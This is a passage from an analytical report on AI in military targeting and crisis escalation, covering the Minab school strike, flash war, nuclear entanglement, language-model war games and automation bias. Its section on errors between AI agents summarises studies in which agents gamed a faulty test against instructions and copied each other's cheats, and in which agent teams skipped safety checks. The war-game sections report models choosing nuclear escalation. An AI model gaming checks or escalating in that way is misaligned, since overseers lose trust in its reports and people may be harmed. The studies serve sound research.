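On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours.

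The New York Times (2026) reported that the school was on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and that its site had once been part of the base. US Central Command produced the coordinates for the strike using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to sources in a CNN story published by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

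Reporters have since described several occasions on which someone could have corrected the record.

| Evidence that the record was out of date | What reportedly happened to it |
|---|---|
| Satellite images from about 2016 showed a new fence and a separate entrance for the school | Nobody updated the target record |
| An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 | The note stayed in a tool with no link to the official target database |
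| Business listings and other public information showed a school | Analysts missed it or did not add it to the database |
| The targeting platform warned that intelligence was old and needed checking | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings |

The second row comes from a Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in data. Its automated replacement is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. This is strong evidence for supporters of closer integration, because a working link might have carried the analyst's note to the people choosing targets.

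The problem in the last row is different. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account, based on three sources, that commanders, for "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If the sources are right, the software tracked and displayed the data's age but people overrode the warnings, so a better link would not have changed their decision.

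The case also resembles double counting, because a reviewer who consults the same old record as the previous reviewer adds a signature and a new date but no new evidence. Senator Kaine's office has published a letter to the defence secretary stating that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns. The Decoder also reports that several reviews of the building led to no update.

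Reports disagree about what AI contributed to a deadly US strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly cited reliance on Palantir's AI system. The headline overstates the findings, since the review also reportedly cited outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

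Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They thought the compound had probably been on a US target list long before the war. If so, Maven may have carried forward an old human mistake rather than introduced a new one. But Albergotti wrote in March, months before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings. He also could not establish whether anyone had asked for a computer to compare old and new satellite images.

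Opinio Juris' legal analysis *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a position between these accounts. It argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, and that the greater concern is how AI amplifies existing failures. It might do so by letting commanders attack targets faster than analysts can check them. If checking an old record takes an analyst one hour, checking 1,000 takes 125 analysts a full eight-hour shift, and software that lets commanders attack 1,000 targets in a day doesn't provide those analysts. Commanders could still have had the checks done beforehand, because most fixed targets can be checked before a war starts.

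The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported Congress's demand for them in July, but O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them. Until it does, the public cannot know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, how many other targets carried the same warning, or who decided to proceed. Minab is good evidence that old data can pass through several hands and end in a strike, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the error.

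### Errors that pass between AI agents

Armed forces may also connect AI agents to one another. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon announced an initiative on such agents after the Los Angeles Times investigation. When agents read one another's work, one agent's bad example can influence the others.

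Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it, in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

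In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' submissions. Most of the experiments, including those below, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
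| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The last two rows matter most for linked systems. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still copied it. Rejected entries still influenced later agents because they stayed in the file and showed a method that worked. The experiments did not test whether deleting rejected entries would help, but Vaid suggests trying it.

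The timing of the warning also mattered. When an honest agent warned its team in the group chat about a cheat that carried no label, 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the same warning arrived after the system had accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Vaid also planted honest agents, and when these posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent after three rounds.

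Other results are more reassuring. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, but most of the effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the design of the network, though Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

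A team can also fail without any agent setting a bad example. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programming agents. All of them used Anthropic models. In one task, they built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. With the test patients, catching 95 per cent of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

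Teams of agents generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The same model's gap was only 3 points on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so a good result on one task did not guarantee safety on another.

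The study attributes much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it when they did. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap in the news task.

The gap closed most reliably when the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one agent was responsible for meeting it, with authority to change any other agent's work. Giving the agents a group chat or having them review one another's work did not close it reliably. This fits Leveson's warning about tasks that several controllers share.

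### How far the civilian tests apply

The percentages from these studies should not be applied to military systems, because the agents were writing code or business proposals and no enemy was interfering with them. Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately set conflicting goals, and Vaid gave agents a test they could pass only by breaking a rule. Neither study put agents in charge of simulated forces, as language-model war games do.

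Agents can also copy a cheat from one another, which is different from passing on a wrong label. Vaid's agents copied a method that got their work past a check, even though their instructions prohibited it. The closest military equivalent would be an automated check that someone can pass without doing the work it is meant to confirm. For example, a planning system might accept a target only if its record shows a review within the past 30 days. An agent could meet that requirement by entering today's date without looking at a new image. If other agents could see that the system accepted the target, they might do the same, and hundreds of old records would soon appear recent.

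The conditions behind these results are likely to arise in military networks too, where agents would work from a shared record, an automatic check would mark entries as accepted, and each agent would handle only part of the job. An armed force could run the same experiments on its own planning software with invented targets. It should test the whole team of agents, since neither study found that how an agent behaved alone reliably predicted how it behaved in a group.

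### AI as a check on the network

One argument for AI links is that the same software can find errors people miss. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab, because it can take in far more information than the people who maintain target lists. A simple internet search might have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts quoted by The Decoder want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person.

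Software can also monitor the condition of the network, as NGC2's software already does for its applications. A similar program could learn how often each radar and data link normally reports and warn a crew when one stops reporting. On Gettysburg in 2024, such a warning might have alerted the new watch team that its friendly labels were unreliable.

Vaid's experiments offer some support for AI checkers. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, even though it used the same model as the agents copying them. A model can evidently catch an error in one role that it makes in another, so systems that share a model do not always share every failure. But the reviewer was checking short programs for one known kind of cheating, which is easier than finding an unknown error in a picture of a battlefield.

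A useful checker must also avoid too many false alarms. Suppose the database had wrongly listed 13 civilian buildings among the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran. If a checker caught 90 per cent of such errors and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of correct records, it would flag about 660 targets, of which about 12 would be real mistakes. Analysts would examine about 660 records instead of 13,000, but about 98 per cent of the warnings would be false. Commanders in a hurry might learn to ignore them, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

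A checker that used only the official target database would have found nothing wrong at Minab, because the error was in the database. A comparison with business listings or a recent satellite image could have revealed the error. In the beta-factor model, using separate evidence lowers β, but adding a second program that reads the same record may not.

Separate evidence matters even more when an enemy is deliberately corrupting the data. Small Wars Journal lists several ways to do this, including sending false signals to sensors, tampering with a model's training data, and making one vehicle resemble another. A checker trained on ordinary faults looks for strange-looking data, but an enemy will try to make false data as believable as the simulated attack of November 1979.

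The article recommends that specialist teams attack each model before it enters service and have the power to block it if it fails. It also recommends that suppliers document where their training data came from and that systems keep records nobody can alter. The proposals are sensible, but the article includes no test results showing how much corrupted data they would catch.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely get AI tools designed to prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them. He said unchallenged false assumptions often cause civilian casualties, and AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up the error. In his view, the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards.

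Checking software depends on such reviews because engineers need confirmed mistakes to train it and to measure how many it misses. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review of the Minab strike. The DIA had taken part in the initial damage assessment, according to the version KEYT carried, but by early July the Pentagon had not asked it to do the third and final phase, a phase the agency almost always carries out.

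## How fast a local error can escalate

Analysts had about ten years to correct the outdated target record for the Minab school before the missile struck. In a crisis, people may have only minutes or seconds to correct a false track. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the error crosses a network, how fast the forces that receive it respond, and how fast an opponent reacts to what those forces do.

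Information, forces and governments can move at very different speeds. In June 1980, false missile counts reached Strategic Air Command (SAC) at once, and within two minutes SAC had ordered crews to their bombers, but the Pentagon detected no rise in Soviet readiness. AI links mainly speed up information. They do not reduce the time a fighter needs to take off or oblige a government to answer an incident the same day.

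### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of an error and the resulting harm. A person can prevent the harm only by noticing the error and stopping its effects within that time. According to Scharre, this takes time even when someone is supervising the system, because communications may lag and the supervisor has to understand that something is wrong and work out what to do.

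Suppose a coastal radar reports a missile that does not exist. The false track crosses four links, from the radar through three headquarters to a battery that fires automatically at any track marked hostile. A second radar covering the same area shows nothing, which is a sign of the error from the start. An officer needs 90 seconds to notice the disagreement, check it and phone the battery.

| Links | Pause before firing | Intervention window | Result |
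|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 60 seconds each | None | 240 seconds | Officer has 150 seconds to spare |
| Four at 2 seconds each | None | 8 seconds | Officer is 82 seconds too late |
| Three at 2 seconds, one at 60 | None | 66 seconds | Officer is 24 seconds too late |
| Four at 2 seconds each | 120 seconds | 128 seconds | Officer has 38 seconds to spare |

The faster links remove the officer's chance to intervene, even though the radar, the officer and the battery are unchanged. A deliberate pause before firing restores that chance, while keeping one slow link does not, but the pause would also delay the response to a real missile by two minutes.

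The margins are less safe than they look because the time people need varies. If the officer is equally likely to need any time from 30 to 150 seconds, the 128-second window will be too short about 18 per cent of the time.

Fast links also deliver corrections sooner. Suppose the officer has no telephone and must send the cancellation along the same four links. On the slow network, it arrives after 330 seconds, a minute and a half after the battery has fired. On the fast network with the pause, it arrives after 98 seconds, half a minute before the battery would fire. The safest arrangement in this example is therefore a fast network with a pause before firing.

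### When opponents react to each other

A mistaken shot becomes an international crisis only if another state responds to it. Bracken described how warning systems and weapons had become tightly coupled within each superpower, and he thought the two superpowers were also coupled to each other. In certain respects, he wrote, American and Soviet forces had "combined into a single gigantic nuclear system". Each side used sensors to monitor the other's forces and warning systems, so a precaution on one side could set off a warning on the other.

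His example dates from April 1978 and involved no AI. Two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the US east coast, where they could have struck bomber bases or Washington with very little warning. The US Navy tracked them with underwater microphones. Strategic Air Command raised the alert level at several bases and eventually moved bombers to other airfields, partly to show Moscow that it had noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected the response almost immediately, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions.

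The two sides' reactions calmed the situation that time. Bracken expected the same moves to be more dangerous in a crisis, when dispersing bombers might look like preparation for an attack. At high levels of alert, leaders might be deciding whether to strike first or second rather than whether to go to war.

A simple model separates the size of the reactions from their speed. Suppose each side answers every move with one that is *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, the replies shrink, and the whole exchange adds up to only twice the first move. If *r* is 1.2, the tenth reply is about six times as large as the first move. These results are the same whether ten replies take ten days or ten minutes, but faster replies leave leaders less time to notice that the replies are growing and withhold one. Automation could also raise *r*, if software follows a rule to answer a move that a commander would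 have ignored.

### Flash war and the 2010 stock market crash

Scharre's "flash war" is the extreme case, in which the replies come too fast for anyone to hold one back. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each side automates more of its responses, because the slower side expects to lose.
2. Neither side shows the other its software, so nobody can test how the two sets of programs will interact.
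3. An unexpected interaction therefore first appears in a real confrontation.
4. The programs do serious damage before people understand what is happening.

His main evidence comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. The official report, by two US regulators, traced the start of the fall to a program selling a very large holding. The program sold without regard to price or time and finished in 20 minutes, when such a sale would normally have taken several hours.

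Other firms' high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought what this program was selling. After several minutes they began selling too, and rapidly passed the same contracts among themselves while the price fell. This could happen without any program malfunctioning.

The main futures contract reached its lowest price of the day at 2:45:28 p.m., just as an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. According to IFM, a US institute for financial education, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. The safeguard is meant to prevent falling prices from triggering automatic sell orders that push prices lower still. The timing suggests the pause helped stop the fall, though the low price was also attracting buyers who meant to keep what they bought.

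Regulators then extended the idea to individual shares. Rules they approved in June 2010 required exchanges to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Small crashes continued, and Scharre reports that such safeguards halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

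The cause of the 2010 crash remains disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance behind the crash. Independent researchers found several causes. Scharre's narrower conclusion, that automated trading made the fall worse, fits all these accounts. If someone did provoke the trading programs on purpose, the crash more closely resembles war, where an enemy would try to do the same.

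The comparison is weaker in other respects. The trading programs could complete a trade without human approval, and a trade is only an electronic record. Most military actions need approval, and ships, aircraft and troops take time to move. A flash war is therefore most plausible where both sides' actions are nearly instantaneous and already automated, as in cyber operations, jamming and some missile and drone defences.

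The biggest difference is that the exchange could stop all the traders at once, because every order in that futures market passed through its computers. In war, Scharre writes, there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'". A commander can pause only one side's forces, and the opponent may use the pause to attack.

Talking to the opponent may not stop a false alarm from escalating. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket launches and reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. Scharre points out that if Soviet leaders had used the hotline to ask Washington whether it had fired, they would have had little reason to believe a denial.

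The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that armed forces should copy the safeguards used in financial markets. One force could do so within its own network, for example by stopping automatic engagements when their number suddenly exceeds what the sensor data support. That would limit the force's own errors but would not stop an exchange between two opponents.

A ban on autonomous weapons might not be enough to prevent a flash war. In a fictional scenario by three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), a flash war leads to a limited nuclear exchange even though neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely this is, but if officers routinely approve what their software recommends, two forces could react to each other almost as fast as their software does.

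### Entanglement

Nuclear and non-nuclear forces are entangled when they share sensors, communications or bases. A local error can then lead to nuclear escalation, because damage to a shared system can look like preparation for nuclear war. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten shared command and warning systems, including satellites and sites far from any fighting.

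Until the mid-1980s, US early-warning satellites served only to detect nuclear-armed missiles. They now also direct missile defences towards conventional ones, Acton writes in a passage quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. An enemy that wants its conventional missiles to get through therefore has a reason to disable satellites that the United States also needs to detect a nuclear attack.

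*Escalation through Entanglement* describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear use:

- **Crisis instability:** A state fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them soon.
- **Misinterpreted warning:** A state mistakes a conventional attack on a shared system for the opening of a nuclear one.
- **The damage-limitation window:** A state fears losing the information it would need to limit the harm of a nuclear war, for instance by destroying enemy missiles before launch, and acts while it still can.

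Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call escalation accidental when a state did not mean to commit the act at all, as when equipment malfunctions, and inadvertent when the state meant to act but did not know it was crossing an opponent's red line. Entanglement mainly creates inadvertent escalation, which better control of one's own weapons does not prevent.

Acton writes mostly about attacks, but a fault could cause the same fear. If a warning satellite stops transmitting in peacetime, its operators will probably suspect a fault. They may suspect an attack if the same loss of signal comes a day after the enemy has destroyed another satellite.

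AI targeting software could make inadvertent escalation more likely. A program that ranks targets by their conventional military value might put a communications station near the top of its list. If the database has no field showing that the station also carries nuclear orders, nobody who reviews the list will see the danger of striking it. Adding that field would be a simple safeguard, but intelligence agencies may not know which of an opponent's systems have both roles.

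Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, adds that the United States cut costs after the Cold War partly by keeping fewer backups for nuclear communications, and that American, Russian and Chinese plans for conventional war all include attacks on command systems. He thinks the simplest remedy is to make officers aware of the problem. Officers who know that an attack on a shared satellite may have a conventional purpose are less likely to overreact, and those planning such an attack may reconsider.

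Some Russian specialists share his concern. In *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov warn that even a local conflict could quickly grow into a global nuclear war. They say politicians and officers, including those in Russia, underestimate this danger because they firmly believe that any escalation would be deliberate.

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* takes the opposite view, pointing out that states have attacked systems capable of both nuclear and conventional use without causing a nuclear war. It suggests that entanglement may even deter attacks because leaders find them too risky. This record is reassuring about aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of weapon, but it is less relevant to Acton's main worry, the loss of warning and communications during a war between major nuclear powers, which has never been tested.

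CJADC2 could further entangle nuclear and conventional systems, but little about this is public. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's strategy made integration with nuclear command, control and communications the fourth of its five lines of effort. The public summary does not specify whether AI software would process what passes between the nuclear and conventional systems. "Integration" could mean anything from letting a conventional commander see that a satellite has a nuclear role, which would reduce the risk, to sending nuclear and conventional orders through the same equipment, which would increase it. Promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons do not remove the risk, because a fault affecting both systems could mislead those people too.

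### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can put language models through the same crisis hundreds of times, which they cannot do with real governments. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play all eight nations in separate runs of a 14-day war game. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and a few games included nuclear attacks. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback escalated most severely. All five models are now several generations old.

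In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Reducing its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to consider ways of de-escalating before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times in ten games.

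Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result shows that simple precautions can reduce escalation, at least for one model. But they did not measure whether the nations that escalated less still achieved their aims. If fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, a careless instruction might increase it just as easily.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement, and the options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

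Depending on the model, 64 to 86 per cent of appearances included an action that Payne ranked at or above the use of tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be just a threat, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, a model that seems restrained in tests without a deadline may not be restrained under time pressure.

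Payne's games also included occasional accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed the change only to that model. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 entered all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation raised both choices to the maximum. An accident during a diplomatic protest would probably have done far less harm, which fits Bracken's view that errors are most dangerous when forces are already on alert.

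Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation:

- Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.
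- A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option on some occasions and a non-nuclear one on others.
- The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some such differences may reflect the countries' real doctrines.
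- Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by up to 8 percentage points, depending on the model.

The inconsistency matters for military staffs because an officer who asks once will get a confident recommendation, with no sign that the same model might have given a quite different one a minute later.

The two 2026 studies count different things, which partly explains why they seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons in about 27 per cent of games that long. Payne also ranks the threat of a strategic strike above the use of tactical weapons, so his totals include some threats. The rest of the gap is probably because his models faced an opponent who was also escalating.

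Simulations like these can show how a model's choices change when researchers alter one condition, such as the deadline or the wording, but not how likely a real crisis is to escalate. Neither 2026 study tested people on the same scenarios as the models. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

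The simulations also make the model either the decision-maker or the decision-maker's only adviser, whereas a military staff would compare its suggestion with others. Jensen and colleagues gave their models no option to ask for more information, which a sensible officer would do with a doubtful report. A turn in a game also has no fixed length. The games therefore provide evidence about how far models escalate, but very little about how fast.

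### The case that AI buys time

The opposing argument is that faster and better information gives leaders more time to think and less reason to panic. Horowitz and colleagues accept that automation can tighten coupling and that people may trust it too much, but they expect many uses of automation in nuclear operations, if designed properly, to reduce accidents and "buy more time for decision-makers in a crisis". Scharre, who also warned about flash war, co-wrote this paper. The two positions are compatible because the paper's argument concerns machines that inform people, while the flash war warning concerns machines that act.

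In the example of the four links, suppose a real missile will arrive ten minutes after the radar detects it. The slow network takes four minutes to deliver the track, leaving six for a decision. The fast network takes eight seconds, which gives leaders nearly four more minutes to decide, unless someone orders crews to fire sooner.

Acton's work gives this argument some support. He worries about leaders who are frightened because they have lost information, so a network that keeps working under attack could make them less likely to assume the worst. Officers quickly recognised the 1979 and 1980 alarms as false because satellite and radar data reached them directly, which also supports the argument.

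Political decisions have also remained slow, even when military events were fast. Horowitz and colleagues write that accidents have often raised tensions between states but have not led to escalation, and that no known war began by accident. They cite a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, with the claim in its title that preemptive wars "almost never happen". No wider war between the United States and Iran followed the Flight 655 shootdown.

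This record is encouraging but limited. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons since 1949. If the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear war had been constant, 77 years without one would statistically rule out only a risk above about 4 per cent a year. Most of those years also came before AI linked military command systems. Slow political decision-making offers less protection when commanders have approved defensive actions in advance, because fighters may take off or interceptors may fire before any minister is told.

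Designers can build slack into even automatic systems. Former Soviet officers have described Perimeter, a partly automatic system meant to ensure retaliation if a nuclear strike killed the country's leaders. Accounts differ, but Horowitz and colleagues report that after detecting a nuclear explosion, it was supposed to check for contact with the military command and then wait between about 15 minutes and an hour. Its designers evidently did not think it had to act within seconds.

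Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate to accept the riskiest automation. An opponent's faster network could increase that fear, so when one side gains time to decide, the other may automate more and leave itself less time.

The two positions differ on what happens to the time that AI saves. To test them, armed forces could record, for each serious alert, when the first sign of an error appeared, when someone questioned it, when forces moved and when the correction reached them. If AI links give people more time, they should catch more errors before anything moves, and the interval between a warning and an irreversible action should stay the same or grow. If the critics are right, that interval should shrink, and more corrections should arrive too late.

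Reactions between opponents need a separate test. In an exercise, two teams could use automated systems new to both of them and face the same staged incident with the automation on and off. Observers would measure how quickly each reply came and whether it was larger than the last. Repeating the exercise with both teams already on high alert would test the condition for which there is the least historical evidence.

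## Where people must be able to stop the chain

The time a faster network saves helps commanders only if someone can use it to stop an error. Armed forces usually promise to keep a person in control, but on the Gettysburg people watched the displays for almost five minutes and nobody ordered the crew to hold fire. An intervention point is a place in a chain of events where a person can notice an error and stop its effects. An approval button counts as an intervention point only if the person asked to press it could realistically refuse.

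### What an intervention point requires

The time available to intervene has to be longer than people actually take to notice a problem, check it and act, under difficult conditions as well as in demonstrations.

The person also needs evidence that did not come through the link in question. Officers recognised the false alarms of 1980 because they could look at satellite and radar data directly.

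Authority to refuse matters as much as evidence. If officers have to explain their refusals but not their approvals, they will soon learn to approve. Sailors on the aircraft carriers, by contrast, could halt flight operations and knew that nobody would punish them for being wrong.

The stop order must then reach the weapon, and an order sent over the same network as the error might arrive late or not at all. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, describes a key-operated "fire inhibit switch" on ships with the Aegis system. Turning the key disables the missile launchers regardless of the software's output.

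Crews must practise working with the link cut beforehand. An officer who has never fought without the shared picture will hesitate to cut the link, even after starting to distrust the picture.

An intervention can fail if any of these five conditions is missing. If each holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only 59 per cent of the time. A rule that only requires human approval gives people formal authority to refuse but doesn't guarantee the other four conditions.

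### Automation bias

Automation bias is the over-reliance on automated systems that Hawley described in Patriot crews. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not report it, or to follow a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it.

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, reports both errors among 25 airline pilots flying a simulator. The pilots missed about half of the events that the automation failed to report. The automation also falsely reported an engine fire, and every pilot who received that warning shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed it running normally. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Investigators therefore need recorded data as well as interviews to learn why a crew trusted a machine.

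Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or allies. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, and had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

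These participants had committed to an answer before the robot gave its own. Designers sometimes suggest this order to protect against automation bias, but it was not enough here. However, the participants were students and members of the public, and the task was hard enough that taking advice seemed sensible. The results show that people can easily defer to a machine, but they don't measure how often trained officers do so.

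Training may not steadily reduce deference to AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers respond similarly, a short introductory course could increase their confidence in the software before it improves their judgement.

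*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, cites an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. Relying on AI can also erode the skills people need to catch its mistakes.

More reliable software can make the whole system more dangerous if operators' vigilance falls fast enough. Suppose software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and operators catch 80 per cent of the errors, so two errors in every 100 cases get through. If better software is wrong in 1 per cent of cases but operators catch only 10 per cent of the errors, slightly less than one error per 100 cases gets through. The better software is still safer, but a tenfold reduction in its errors has cut the number that get through by only about half, and operators no longer expect the errors that remain.

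Pfaff adds that reliability is a poor guide when software proposes plans or predicts an enemy's intentions. An officer can in principle check whether an object is a tank, but a plan's success or failure doesn't prove whether it was a good plan. Linked systems also move people from combining reports to interpreting the combined picture. That saves labour, but staff lose a chance to notice that two reports conflict.

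### What Petrov's doubt contributed

Stanislav Petrov's decision in September 1983 is the most famous case of a person overruling a warning system, though it involved no AI. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very tense. Petrov's computers reported one American missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable.

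Stanislav Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a real first strike, and he knew that the satellite system was new and imperfect. He told the BBC in 2013 that another group of operators had reported seeing no missiles, although under the protocol he was supposed to rely on the computer. The computer had neither that separate evidence nor an idea of what a real attack would look like.

He was never certain, and later put the odds at about even. He also thought that his civilian training had helped, and that the professional soldiers who usually worked the same shift would have reported an attack. His superiors reprimanded him for not keeping the log up to date.

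Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His report would have gone to senior commanders, who could have waited for ground radars to confirm or contradict it, so nobody can know whether his doubt prevented a war. But a safeguard that depends on who is on duty is weak even if it works once. If a single officer had judged each of the roughly 1,500 American false alarms from 1979 to 1982, with a 99.9 per cent chance of being right each time, the chance of at least one mistake would have been about 78 per cent.

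His main reason could also have misled him. The simulated attack of November 1979 showed more than 200 missiles, so an officer who trusted warnings of large attacks and doubted warnings of small ones might have believed it. An enemy who knew of this habit could open with a small attack. The direct sensor data that showed the American alarms were false were a better safeguard, because any officer on duty could use them.

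### Five places to stop an error

Armed forces could require a check at several points between the first report and the last shot. The times below are rough estimates, since actual times depend on the system and the threat.

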